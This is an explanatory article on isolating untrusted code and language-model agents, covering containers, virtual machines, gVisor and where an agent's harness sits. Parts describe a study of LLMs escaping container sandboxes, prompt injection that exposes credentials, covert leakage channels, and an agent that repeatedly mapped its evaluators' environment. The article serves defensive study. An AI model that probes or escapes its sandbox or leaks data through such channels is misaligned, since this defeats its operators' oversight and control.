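# Virtual machines and hardware-backed isolation for untrusted code and language-model agents

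## What does it mean to isolate untrusted code?

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that its operator does not fully trust. The code may be a customer's program on a rented cloud server, a script on a web page, or a command that a language model has just written. Some sandboxes are containers, which give a group of programs a restricted view of an operating system they share with other programs. Others are virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word for environments that limit a model's access to outside systems and data while evaluators observe its behaviour. All of these extend protections that ordinary operating systems have had for decades. Opening a file illustrates most of those protections.

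### A program asks for a file

A process is a running program with its own memory and its own share of processor time. All the processes on a machine share one kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and the processes themselves. The processor enforces the kernel's control through privilege levels. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, where it can execute instructions that drive devices or change the layout of memory. Processes run in user mode, where the processor blocks those instructions.

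A text editor that needs the file notes.txt therefore cannot read the disk itself and has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. On Linux the call is named "open", and the editor supplies the file's path and specifies whether to open it for reading, writing or both. A special instruction then switches the processor to supervisor mode and jumps to an address that the kernel fixed in advance. If the program could choose the address, it might skip the permission check. The kernel checks the request against the file's permissions. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, a successful call returns a file descriptor, a small number that the editor uses in later reads and writes. If the kernel refuses access, the editor gets an error code instead.

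The editor also cannot read the file's contents from memory, where the kernel or another process may already hold a copy. The addresses a process uses are virtual, and the processor translates them into physical locations using a page table. The kernel keeps a separate table for each process, and only code in supervisor mode can change a table. The editor therefore has no way to address memory that has no entry in its table.

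This arrangement protects processes from one another's bugs, but it protects less well against a hostile program. The usual permission check depends on which user the process runs as, so a script that a developer downloads and starts can open nearly everything the developer can, including private keys. For this reason, *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code on Linux, requires the sandbox to deny access to the rest of the developer's home directory by default. The check also happens when a file is opened. The resulting descriptor keeps working after someone deletes the file's name, and one process can pass it to another. A sandboxed program can therefore reach whatever its operator handed it at the start, as well as whatever it can obtain later.

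### What has to hold, and against whom

According to the lecture notes in MIT's *OS design* (2025), kernel designers assume that user code is actively malicious and that kernel code is trustworthy and written by competent, well-meaning people. The notes add that kernels still have bugs, any of which may be exploitable.

Everything on the trustworthy side of that line belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A component is "trusted" if the isolation depends on it, whether or not anyone has verified it. Linux has a large TCB because the file system, network code and device drivers all run inside one privileged program with no isolation between them. A flaw in an obscure driver can therefore do as much damage as a flaw in the permission check.

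NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an ordinary process, these are mostly the system calls. Blocking most of these calls shrinks the attack surface but not the trusted computing base, because the same kernel still handles the remaining calls.

How much either matters depends on the threat model, which NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes as a risk assessment covering both the attack and the defence. In practice it states who the attacker is, what the attacker already has and which attacks the designer has excluded. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit threat model for a test of language models. The attacker already has a command line inside a Linux container, in most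 tasks with full administrative rights there, and can reach both the host and the internet over the network. The testers tell it to escape, but not which weakness they have left for it, and nobody monitors it. The threat model excludes side channels in the hardware, attacks on the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and attempts to persuade a human operator to help.

In most accounts of computer crime the intruder has to break in before running any code. Marchand and colleagues point out that an agent's operator grants code execution by design, so the whole question is whether the agent can leave the place where it already runs. They also give "escape" a meaning that a program can check: the model has escaped if it retrieves the text of one particular file on the host's file system, outside everything that belongs to the container. (The "host" in these tests is itself a virtual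 machine, so a success harms nothing.)

More generally, an escape is access outside the sandbox that the boundary should have prevented. This definition depends on what the operator intended. Suppose an operator gives a sandboxed program a folder of customer records and an open internet connection, and the program posts the records on a public site. The program has leaked the records, but it hasn't escaped in the technical sense because no boundary failed.

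### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic treatment of that kind of loss. It imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, called a service, on confidential data. Lampson assumed it was known how to stop the service from reading or altering anything the customer had not given it access to. The service could still harm the customer in two ways. It could compute the wrong answer, which would at least leave the customer with evidence, or it could pass the data to the service's owner, which would generally leave no sign. The confinement problem is to prevent this leak by running an arbitrary program so that it can transmit information to nobody except its caller. Lampson did not require that every program still work under confinement, only that none be able to leak.

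Stopping a program from leaking data is harder than stopping it from writing to a disk. A write must go through a system call, which the kernel can refuse, but a leak can use any effect of the program that someone outside can observe. Lampson's list starts with obvious routes, such as a service writing the data to a file in its owner's directory or sending it to a process the owner controls. A service can also store the data until its owner next calls it, or encode the data in the bill, which the owner must see to be paid. If the system prevents other programs from using a file while it is open, whether the file is open can convey a bit. The service can also signal through the load it puts on the machine, because another program can detect the slowdown. That signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observed that suitable encoding will get information through reliably as long as the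 effect is greater than zero.

Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are effects not designed to carry information. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would block them all, but he considered this impractical because even routine requests to the kernel count as calls, as do the kernel's own interventions to manage memory or share processor time. His workable rule lets a confined program call others if each of them is either trusted or also confined. The kernel's developers must then identify and close every channel. Lampson thought it unlikely that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

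For bills and system load, he proposed masking, in which the caller decides in advance what the outside world will see, such as an agreed price. The kernel then makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating unnecessary disk activity. This can take a lot of computing resources. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate takes fewer, though whether modern shared hardware allows even that is a separate question.

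### Host, neighbours and data

Isolating a program can mean preventing it from damaging the host, interfering with other tenants of the same machine, or leaking the data it holds. The mechanisms for these goals overlap, but a sandbox can achieve one and fail at another.

Protecting the host means keeping its kernel, files and devices out of the program's reach. The neighbours need separate protection because a program can harm them without touching the host's files, for example by using up all the memory or processor time. On a cloud server the neighbours are other customers, but for agents they are often the same customer's other tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, describes coding agents that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with network restrictions, resource quotas and a private copy of the file system, so that one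 run cannot contaminate the next.

A crude way to keep data in is to disconnect the machine from the network. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) considers this for a hypothetical AI of human ability or beyond. The paper was among the first to treat AI containment as a computer security problem, with threat modelling as one of seven subproblems, and it presents containment as a way to test such systems safely, not as a lasting substitute for making them safe. It argues that physical disconnection is not enough, because it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware, which a contained program could modify in order to persist. In the opposite failure, which is in principle at least as common, a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access may fully protect its host and neighbouring machines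 while all the data inside it leaks out.

Today's agents can seldom work without a network connection. *Sandlock* lists language-model services, software package registries and documentation sites among the places they legitimately need to reach. The same sandbox must block transfers to hosts that an attacker controls. In Lampson's vocabulary, the permitted connections are legitimate channels, like the bill. His remedy for the bill was to agree on a price beforehand, which fits these connections badly because nobody can fix the wording of a search query before the model composes it.

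### Where the boundary runs in an agent

An agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a harness that connects them. In *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, an engineering post from the company Mendral, Luzzardi describes the harness as a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt, receives a reply, runs any tool calls in the reply, returns the results to the model and repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

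An agent might be given the task of repairing a failing software test. The model's first reply contains a request to run the test. The harness, an ordinary program, reads the request, has a shell run the command, and includes the error message in the next prompt. Later replies contain requests to view a source file, change it, and run the test again. Throughout, the model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

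An operator can isolate those actions alone or the entire loop. Chase (2026), writing for the agent-software company LangChain, calls the first pattern "sandbox as tool" and the second "agent in sandbox".

When the whole harness runs inside the sandbox, there is one container, one file system and one lifetime to manage, and harnesses written for a laptop run unchanged. The harness calls the model from there, so the sandbox needs a connection to the model's provider and usually a key. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation calls this arrangement convenient for prototypes, but warns that it puts the controlling program and the model-directed work behind the same boundary. Anthropic first ran its hosted agents this way but later changed the design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that model-written code ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection (text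 planted in something the model reads, to redirect it) could expose them just by persuading the model to look at its own environment. Anthropic could have issued credentials with narrower powers, but judged that this would rely on a guess about what a model cannot do with a limited credential, and that the guess would become less reliable over time.

Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the container. The harness now treats the container as one more tool, sending it a command and getting back a string of text. For many outside services, credentials are stored in a vault, and a proxy fetches them and makes the call. If the container dies, the tool call fails and the harness can start another container. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may never use, and the median delay before the first output fell by roughly 60 per cent. AISI chose the same layout for Inspect, its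 framework for testing models, which runs outside the sandbox and sends in commands as the model requests them.

Luzzardi, who also favours this placement, overstates its protection in writing that once the credentials are outside, "There's nothing in there for the agent to escape to". A vault prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse, and an agent allowed to push code to a repository can push bad code without ever seeing the password. The harness also becomes part of the attack surface, since it acts on text that the model wrote. According to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation, the main process handles each tool call, and only the work behind it, such as a shell command, goes to the isolated environment. Luzzardi reports a related gap in Mendral's harness, which sends requests for some file paths to the sandbox and others to a shared database. A shell command bypasses that sorting,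 and Luzzardi concedes that the checks meant to catch such commands can miss some.

In one of its services, OpenAI runs the harness and exchanges tool calls and results with a sandbox that either OpenAI or the customer operates. If the customer operates the sandbox, the trusted computing base spans two companies.

Under either placement the model is usually somewhere else. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, run on the provider's servers, and the sandbox holds no part of them. Deleting the container ends the code that was running there and leaves the model untouched. In Anthropic's design a fresh harness can even read the log of the session and resume from the last recorded event. "Containing the agent" therefore mostly means containing the code it runs and the connections it has. (Someone who runs a downloadable model on the same machine has the weights to guard as well.)

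Those connections can also reveal a good deal about the outside environment to code inside the sandbox. AISI prompted an agent in one of its own sandboxes to learn what it could about its surroundings. The agent inferred an AISI employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. It also worked out from its configuration files how an internal proxy routed and authenticated its calls. A single call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a chronology of the institute's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

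## How does a virtual machine separate a guest from its host?

A virtual machine, called a guest, runs its own kernel instead of sharing the host's. A hypervisor runs beneath the guest, supplies it with memory and processor time, and blocks its access to the rest of the host. A hostile program that takes over the guest's kernel controls the guest, but still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

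A guest is hard to separate from its host because the guest's kernel is designed to control a machine. It changes page tables, controls disks and turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work and respond to a device. The guest kernel must be able to do these things to its virtual machine but not to the real one.

### The condition of 1974

In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out what a processor must provide for software to separate a guest from its host. They called the controlling software a virtual machine monitor, a name that now often means a companion program that supplies virtual devices. In *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* (2006), two VMware engineers, Adams and Agesen, summarise what the 1974 paper required of a monitor. Programs must run as they would on the real hardware, apart from timing. The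 hardware must execute the great majority of their instructions directly, and the monitor must manage all the hardware's resources.

Popek and Goldberg proved that such a monitor is possible if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. An instruction is sensitive if it can change the processor's mode or the memory available to the program, or if its result depends on the mode or on the program's position in real memory. A privileged instruction runs in supervisor mode but traps in user mode, meaning the processor stops the program and jumps to a handler.

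Their proof describes how to build one, using a method called trap-and-emulate. The monitor runs the whole guest, including its kernel, in user mode. Harmless instructions execute at full speed. When the guest kernel tries to turn off interrupts, the instruction traps to the monitor, which records that this guest's interrupts are off. The monitor then resumes the guest at the next instruction and holds back the guest's interrupts until it turns them on again. The real processor's interrupts stay on throughout.

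The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a processor that doesn't meet it may still support virtual machines by another method. The proof also assumes a simplified computer without devices or interrupts. Real guests need both, and much of the host code that handles a guest's data is there to provide them.

### Why the x86 failed, and two remedies

The x86 processors in 1990s personal computers did not meet the condition. In *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, Robin and Irvine (2000) examined all of the Pentium's roughly 250 documented instructions and found 17 that were sensitive but did not trap.

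One of them, popf, loads a set of processor flags from memory, including the flag that turns interrupts on and off. In supervisor mode it changes that flag, but in user mode the processor leaves the flag unchanged and does not trap. A guest kernel running in user mode could therefore execute popf to turn off its interrupts, and the hypervisor would keep delivering them because it received no trap. Popek and Goldberg explicitly excluded instructions that merely do nothing in user mode from their definition of privileged instructions. Other instructions on Robin and Irvine's list return information about the real machine. Three of them store the contents of registers that locate the system's protection tables, so a guest that used them would get the host's values, or another guest's, instead of its own.

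VMware got around the problem in 1998 with binary translation, which *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor* (Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2010) describes. Guest applications ran directly on the processor because they were already written for user mode. The guest's kernel code never ran in its original form. Just before each stretch of it was due to run, the hypervisor read up to 12 instructions, wrote a safe version into a private cache and ran that. It copied most instructions unchanged, but it replaced the instruction that disables interrupts with an ordinary one that cleared a bit in its record of the virtual processor. Starting and shutting down Windows XP required nearly a million translations, but at three microseconds each they took only about three seconds of a one-minute test.

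The translated code shared an address space with the hypervisor, so VMware used segmentation to protect the hypervisor from it. Segmentation is an older x86 feature that can cap the addresses a program uses. Bugnion, Devine and colleagues (2012), in *Bringing Virtualization to the x86 Architecture with the Original VMware Workstation*, credit segmentation with letting translated code run at close to hardware speed. AMD dropped the segment limits when it extended the x86 to 64 bits, then restored them in a later revision to support virtualisation. Intel never restored them, so VMware's 64-bit guests on Intel processors had to use the hardware support for virtualisation then arriving.

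That support, Intel's VT-x and AMD's AMD-V, appeared in 2005 and 2006. It made trap-and-emulate possible on the x86 without translation.

### Guest mode and VM exits

VT-x and AMD-V add a guest mode to the processor. This mode is independent of the older user and supervisor modes, so the guest has both inside guest mode and the host has both outside it. The guest's kernel runs in supervisor mode, as its developers intended, and the popf instruction behaves normally. The hypervisor keeps control by specifying which events stop the guest.

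The hypervisor keeps a control block, a data structure in memory, for each virtual processor. AMD calls it the virtual machine control block, and Intel calls it the virtual machine control structure. The block holds the guest's saved state, control bits that select which events stop the guest, and fields in which the processor records why it stopped. To start the guest, the hypervisor executes a special instruction that loads the saved state and switches to guest mode. When one of the selected events occurs, the processor performs a VM exit, saving the guest's state in the block, loading the hypervisor's state and continuing in the hypervisor. If the guest tried to read from a device port, the block now contains the port's number and the width and direction of the transfer. The hypervisor emulates the operation, puts the result in the guest's saved state and starts the guest again.

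Some instructions always cause an exit to the hypervisor. For example, cpuid reports the processor's features, and the hypervisor can return a shorter list to the guest. Other instructions cause an exit only if the hypervisor has configured the processor to do so. The processor handles popf without an exit by giving the guest its own copy of the flags to change.

System calls inside the guest do not cause exits either, because the guest's kernel handles them without involving the host's kernel. The main attack surface exposed to the guest is therefore the exits and the virtual devices behind them. A hostile program usually has to control the guest's kernel before it can use these freely, but many sandboxes give it that control from the start by running it as the guest's administrator.

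Exits were at first so slow that the new hardware was often slower than binary translation. Adams and Agesen ran a program that only creates and destroys 40,000 processes. It took 6.0 seconds on the bare machine, 36.9 seconds under binary translation and 106.4 seconds with hardware support. A round trip from guest to hypervisor and back took thousands of processor cycles on their Pentium 4. By 2010, Agesen and colleagues put the figure at several hundred. A larger improvement came from eliminating the most common exits, which the guest caused by managing its own memory.

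### Two translations for every address

A process in a guest uses guest virtual addresses, which the guest kernel's page table translates into guest physical addresses. On a real machine these would identify locations in the memory chips, but in a guest they need a second translation, controlled by the hypervisor, into host physical addresses.

Suppose a process in the guest reads from its virtual page 7. The guest's page table maps page 7 to guest physical page 3, which the hypervisor maps to host page 812. Another guest's physical page 3 is stored in host page 95. The first guest's kernel can rewrite its own page table freely, but every page number it writes there refers to a guest physical page. It cannot reach host page 95 unless the hypervisor has mapped one of the guest's physical pages there.

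Early hypervisors ran on processors that could follow only one page table, so they built a shadow page table that combined both translations. In this example, it would map page 7 directly to host page 812. The processor used the shadow table instead of the guest's own. To keep the two consistent, the hypervisor marked the guest's page tables as read-only, so that every change to them caused an exit and it could update the shadow. Using a page that had no shadow entry also caused an exit, and the hypervisor then checked the guest's own table. If the page was missing there too, the hypervisor passed the fault on to the guest's kernel. Otherwise, it filled in the shadow entry and resumed the guest, which could detect the interruption only by timing it. Switching between processes also caused an exit. Creating a process involves all of these operations, which explains the 106 seconds.

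Processors from 2007 and 2008 onwards can perform both translations themselves. The hypervisor maintains a nested page table (Intel calls it an extended page table), which maps guest physical to host physical addresses, and the control block holds the table's location. The guest can then edit its own page tables, handle page faults and switch between processes without any exits. An exit occurs only if the nested table has no suitable entry. The hypervisor then supplies a page of memory, treats the access as one to a virtual device, or refuses it.

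The cost is a longer search. A page table is a tree, usually with four levels, and the processor reads one entry per level to find the table at the next. An ordinary process therefore needs four reads. In a guest, each of the four guest tables has a guest physical address, which the processor must translate before it can read the table. That takes four reads in the nested table, plus one for the guest's entry. After four levels the processor has made 20 reads and obtained the guest physical address of the data, which takes four more reads to translate:

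4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24

Counting addresses gives the same total. The search involves five guest physical addresses, one for each of the four guest tables and one for the data. Each takes four nested reads to translate and one more to read what is stored there, which makes 25 reads. The last read fetches the data and is not part of the translation, so the total is (4 + 1) × (4 + 1) − 1 = 24. *Accelerating Two-Dimensional Page Walks for Virtualized Systems* (Bhargava, Serebrin and colleagues, 2008) gives the general formula as nm + n + m for a guest table of n levels and a nested table of m. Newer processors also allow five-level tables, for which the maximum is 35.

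Processors seldom do this much work, because they keep recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer, and search the tables only when a translation is missing from it. Further caches hold entries from the tables' upper levels, which many searches share. When Bhargava and colleagues simulated a processor without these further caches, a search took about four times as long in a guest as outside one, rather than six. With them, according to *Page Tables* (2020), a search averages 4.4 memory accesses in a guest and 1.5 outside one. Large pages also shorten searches, since a 2-megabyte page needs one fewer level of tables than the usual 4-kilobyte page. Agesen and colleagues found that nested tables usually performed better than shadow tables overall, though a program that stays in one address space gains little from them.

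Nested tables also make it simpler for the hypervisor to isolate the guest. Shadow-table code has to interpret page tables written by a possibly hostile kernel, which may be changing them on another virtual processor at the same time. With nested tables, the hardware does most of that interpretation, and the hypervisor mainly maintains its own table.

### Guests that run guests

Nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines, brings the older code back into use. Some operating systems run virtual machines internally to separate their components. A company that rents a virtual machine and wants to start microVMs (virtual machines with very few devices) inside it generally needs nested virtualisation too.

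The processor supports only one real hypervisor at a time, so every exit from the inner guest goes to the host's hypervisor. The host's hypervisor either handles the exit or presents it to the guest's hypervisor as an exit from that hypervisor's own guest. The guest's hypervisor also prepares a control block for the inner guest. The processor cannot safely use this block directly, because its addresses are guest physical addresses and its settings could give the inner guest access that the outer guest does not have. The host's hypervisor must check the block and merge it with its own settings into a third block, which the processor uses.

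Memory poses a similar problem because an address in the inner guest needs three translations and the hardware performs only two. The first translation uses the inner guest's page table, the second uses the table that the guest's hypervisor maintains, and the third uses the host's. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, reduces the three to two. If the guest's hypervisor uses nested tables, KVM builds a shadow table that combines the last two translations, and the processor handles the first with the inner guest's own table. KVM must again read tables that a guest wrote and keep its shadow table consistent with them.

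Nested virtualisation adds intricate code to the attack surface, all of which processes data structures that a guest supplies. A KVM flaw disclosed in November 2026 affected only AMD hosts with the feature turned on, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). Operators can turn the feature off if their guests do not need it.

### KVM and QEMU

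KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, manages the control blocks, starts the guests, receives their exits and maintains the nested page tables. A companion program, the virtual machine monitor in the modern sense, provides most of the devices. QEMU is a long-established monitor that can emulate many kinds of hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for microVMs, provides only a few devices.

QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the host. At startup it reserves part of its own memory to serve as the guest's, then opens /dev/kvm, a special file through which it sends requests to KVM. It uses these requests to create a virtual machine, register the reserved memory and add one or more virtual processors. A QEMU thread for each virtual processor then makes a system call to run it. KVM switches the physical processor to guest mode, and the system call does not return until something happens that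 KVM cannot handle alone. KVM fills in missing entries of the nested page table itself, and it usually emulates timers and the interrupt controller too, because guests use them constantly. When the guest accesses some other device, the system call returns to QEMU with a description of the access. QEMU emulates the device's response and makes the call again.

An attacker gains less from a flaw in QEMU than from one in KVM. A guest that takes control of QEMU escapes only into a host process. It can then reach whatever that process can, including the guest's disk files and, unless the processor encrypts it, all of the guest's memory. Operators can run the process as a user with few rights and block most of its system calls, so that the attacker needs a second flaw to go further. A guest that takes control of KVM controls the host's kernel, and with it every other guest on the machine.

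The division also complicates a popular argument for virtual machines, that they require trusting less code. *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a 2026 post from Unikraft, which sells microVM hosting, puts the trusted computing base at roughly 200,000 to 250,000 lines for a hypervisor such as KVM and about 40 million for a container that shares the Linux kernel. Unikraft calls the numbers rough, but the bigger problem is that the smaller figure leaves out code the host must trust. KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a host that uses it still has to trust the whole kernel. The figure also omits QEMU, or whatever program takes its place. A virtual machine does reduce the attack surface, because a guest cannot make system calls to the host's kernel, but the line counts do not measure that advantage.

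### Three ways to provide a device

QEMU can fully emulate a real device, such as a particular model of network card. The guest needs no special software because its operating system already has a driver for that model. The driver operates the card by reading and writing its registers, and each access causes an exit. Adams and Agesen found that one read from a port on their 2006 machine took 3,209 cycles directly on the hardware and 15,826 cycles from a guest using hardware support for virtualization. Full emulation also requires reproducing decades of hardware behaviour, including modes that almost nobody uses but that a hostile guest can still select.

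Virtio is an open standard that defines simple devices that exist only in virtual machines, instead of imitating real hardware. The guest installs drivers written for these devices, and each driver communicates with its device through queues in the guest's memory. To make a request, the driver writes one or more descriptors, each with the guest physical address and length of a buffer, adds them to a queue and notifies the device. One notification can cover many requests, which keeps exits rare. The idea of replacing register emulation with a purpose-built interface predates virtio. Robin and Irvine describe a highly secure hypervisor for VAX computers whose guests requested input and output through a special call, because the VAX's device registers were hard to imitate.

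Passthrough gives a guest a real device, such as a graphics processor or a fast network card, instead of an imitated one. The guest's driver controls the device directly, with few exits and little host software involved. This would be dangerous without further protection, because such devices read and write memory on their own (direct memory access). The nested page table restricts only the processor, so a guest could make its network card write incoming data to any address, even inside the host's kernel.

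An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses that devices use, much as the nested page table does for the processor. When a device is assigned to a guest, the hypervisor sets up tables that cover only that guest's memory, and the IOMMU blocks the device from accessing any other memory. On current hardware, the IOMMU can also restrict which interrupts the device sends, since a forged interrupt could disrupt the host.

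The IOMMU cannot restrict what happens inside the device. If a guest can alter the device's firmware, the software stored on it, the change may remain when the operator gives the device to the next customer. Passthrough reduces the host software that handles the guest's data but adds the device to the trusted computing base.

### One disk write

Tracing a single operation makes it easier to identify the host code that a guest can influence. In this example, a guest running on KVM and QEMU saves a file to its virtio disk, which is itself a file on the host.

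A program in the guest makes a system call to write the data. The guest's kernel copies the data into its own memory, chooses a place on the virtual disk and passes the request to the virtio driver. The driver prepares a header that marks the request as a write and gives the starting sector, and it sets aside one byte for the result. It then adds descriptors for the header, the data and the result byte to the queue. All of this happens inside the guest, so a hostile guest kernel could have written anything in these structures.

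The driver now writes to the device's notification register, which causes a VM exit. KVM finds that QEMU has registered that address for notifications, signals QEMU and restarts the guest. A thread in QEMU reads the descriptors from the queue and converts each guest physical address to the corresponding address in QEMU's own memory. It reads the header, checks that the sectors lie within the disk, calculates the matching position in the disk file and makes a system call to write the data there. The host's kernel handles the call as it would any other program's. QEMU then sets the result byte, marks the request as finished and has KVM send the guest an interrupt.

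| Host code | Where it runs | What it receives from the guest |
|---|---|---|
| KVM's exit handling | Host kernel | The address of the register and the value written to it |
| QEMU's queue handling | QEMU process | Queue positions, and the address, length and links of each descriptor |
| QEMU's virtual disk | QEMU process | The type of request and the starting sector |
| QEMU's disk-file code | QEMU process | The position and length of the write |
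| File system, storage layer and disk driver | Host kernel | The position and length, after QEMU's checks, and the data |
| KVM's interrupt controller | Host kernel | The guest's earlier settings for receiving interrupts |

The queue handling needs the most care. The guest chooses the addresses and lengths, so QEMU must check that every buffer lies entirely within the guest's memory and that every chain of linked descriptors ends. The guest can also change the queue while QEMU reads it, because they share the memory, so QEMU must copy each value before checking it and then use only the copy. The host's file system has less to check because it treats the data as plain bytes and receives numbers that QEMU has already checked.

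Linux's vhost option lets operators move queue handling for some devices from QEMU into the host's kernel, which saves time by avoiding switches between the two. But a mistake in queue handling, the most delicate step, can then compromise the kernel rather than just the QEMU process.

### Hypervisors without a host operating system

Robin and Irvine distinguish hypervisors that run on the bare machine from those that run as an application on a host operating system, and point out that the second kind can be no more secure than that operating system. VMware, which sold both kinds, described its bare-metal product as faster and more robust. KVM fits neither description well because it runs with full privileges directly on the hardware, as a bare-metal hypervisor does, but is part of a general-purpose kernel and runs alongside all of that kernel's other code.

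Xen keeps almost all device drivers out of its hypervisor, a comparatively small program that schedules virtual processors, divides up memory and enforces the boundaries between guests. The drivers belong to a privileged guest called domain 0, which usually runs Linux and also starts and stops the other guests. When a guest writes to its disk, a driver in the guest puts the request in memory that it shares with domain 0. The hypervisor controls the sharing and notifies domain 0, where a second driver interprets the request and performs the write. Xen began on x86 processors without hardware support for virtualization, and it solved the Popek-Goldberg problem by having guests use modified kernels that called the hypervisor instead of executing sensitive instructions.

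Microsoft's Hyper-V has a similar structure. Its hypervisor runs beneath every copy of Windows, including the managing copy. That copy runs in a privileged "root partition" and contains the device drivers. Guests with suitable drivers send their disk and network requests to the root partition through shared memory. For devices that need full emulation, the root partition runs a separate process for each guest, similar to QEMU on Linux.

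VMware's ESX is a bare-metal hypervisor with a different design. According to Agesen and colleagues, its kernel includes its own storage and network software, so a guest's disk request goes to the hypervisor itself. ESX runs a separate monitor for each guest, which they say makes isolation easier to reason about but does not enforce it, because each monitor is a privileged program.

Moving drivers out of the hypervisor prevents a faulty driver from running with the hypervisor's privileges. This helps less if the drivers run in domain 0 or the root partition, since whoever controls those can manage every guest. Xen can go further by placing a driver in a separate guest that has access to one device and no management powers. An attacker who takes over a network driver there gains control of the network card and access to its traffic, but must still get past the hypervisor to reach memory outside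 that guest.

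## How do containers, user-space kernels and microVMs differ?

An unmodified program makes the same system call to open notes.txt whether it runs in a container, under gVisor or in a microVM. In a container, the host's kernel handles the call. Under gVisor, an ordinary host process that imitates a kernel handles it. In a microVM, the guest's own kernel handles it, and the host receives at most a request to read some numbered sectors of a virtual disk. The designs therefore differ in which interface the untrusted code can reach and whose code handles the requests it makes there.

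### Linux containers

A Linux container is one or more ordinary processes that the kernel restricts using several separate features. A runtime such as runc, Docker's default, starts the processes and sets up the restrictions. Namespaces keep the processes in one container from interacting with another's files or processes, as Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) explain in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparison of containers, gVisor and Firecracker. For example, the kernel numbers processes separately for each container, so a program can be process 1 inside its container and process 48,210 on the host. Each container also has its own file tree, so the path to notes.txt may lead to a different file than it does on the host, or to none. Control groups, or cgroups, limit the total memory and processor time that a container's processes can use, which protects other workloads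 on the host.

Linux also divides the powers of its administrator account, root, into about 40 capabilities, such as configuring the network or loading code into the kernel. Container engines normally withhold most of them, so root in a container can do less than root on the host.

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. Based on the filter's check of the call's number and arguments, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process. The filter cannot read memory that an argument points to, such as a file's path, so it can block all attempts to open files but cannot block only attempts to open a private key. In 2020 Docker's default filter blocked 44 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls. The blocked calls were obsolete, needed root or reached things that namespaces do not separate.

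A much narrower filter can work for a program with predictable needs, such as Dangerzone, a tool that opens suspicious documents in a sandbox. According to gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024), it filters system calls, drops capabilities and removes network access so that a malicious document cannot send data out. It is much harder to write a narrow filter for an agent that installs packages and runs whatever the model has just written. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that an Ubuntu 15.04 system needs 224 system calls, plus 52 varieties of ioctl, a catch-all call that programs use to send commands to devices. A filter that allows all of these calls leaves much of the kernel exposed.

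All these restrictions also depend on the kernel that the container shares with the host. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) point out that compromising the kernel breaks the isolation. A flaw in the code behind any permitted call may let a program change the kernel's record of the program's namespaces and capabilities. Anjali and colleagues compare two cloud services. Amazon's AWS ran customers' programs in containers but gave each customer separate virtual machines, while Microsoft's Azure put different customers' containers on one kernel. A kernel flaw could therefore expose one customer to another on Azure but not on AWS.

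### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, inserts a second implementation of Linux's system calls between the program and the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process with its own code for files, memory, processes and networking. When a sandboxed program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel takes no part. If the program has to wait for data from another process in the sandbox, the Sentry may ask the host's kernel to pause a thread, but it composes that request itself. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, no system call ever passes straight through to the host.

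gVisor has two ways of intercepting the calls. The default, Systrap, uses seccomp for an unusual purpose. The filter makes the host's kernel interrupt the program instead of performing the call, and a small piece of gVisor code passes the call's details to the Sentry. The alternative uses KVM to run the program in the processor's guest mode, with the Sentry in the position of the guest's kernel. This needs hardware support for virtualisation but involves no virtual devices. Inside a rented virtual machine, where it would need nested virtualisation, it is generally slower than Systrap.

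A separate process, the Gofer, controls access to files. When the program opens notes.txt, the Sentry passes the request to the Gofer. If the operator has shared that file with the sandbox, the Gofer opens it and returns a file descriptor, which the Sentry uses for reading and writing. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry runs with an empty view of the host's file system. An attacker who took control of the Sentry could use the descriptors it already held but could not open other files on the host. A setting called directfs relaxes this rule by letting the Sentry open files itself. For networking, the Sentry assembles packets with its own code and hands them to a virtual Ethernet device, unless the operator chooses the host's faster network code.

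The Sentry runs under its own seccomp filter. In the version that Anjali and colleagues tested, it offered programs 237 system calls but could make only 53 to the host, or 68 with host networking. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes a two-layer sandbox, in which an attacker who comes in through system calls has to defeat the Sentry and then attack the host's kernel through the few calls that remain. The two kernels share no code, so the same flaw is unlikely to exist in both. Google also wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C, the language of Linux.

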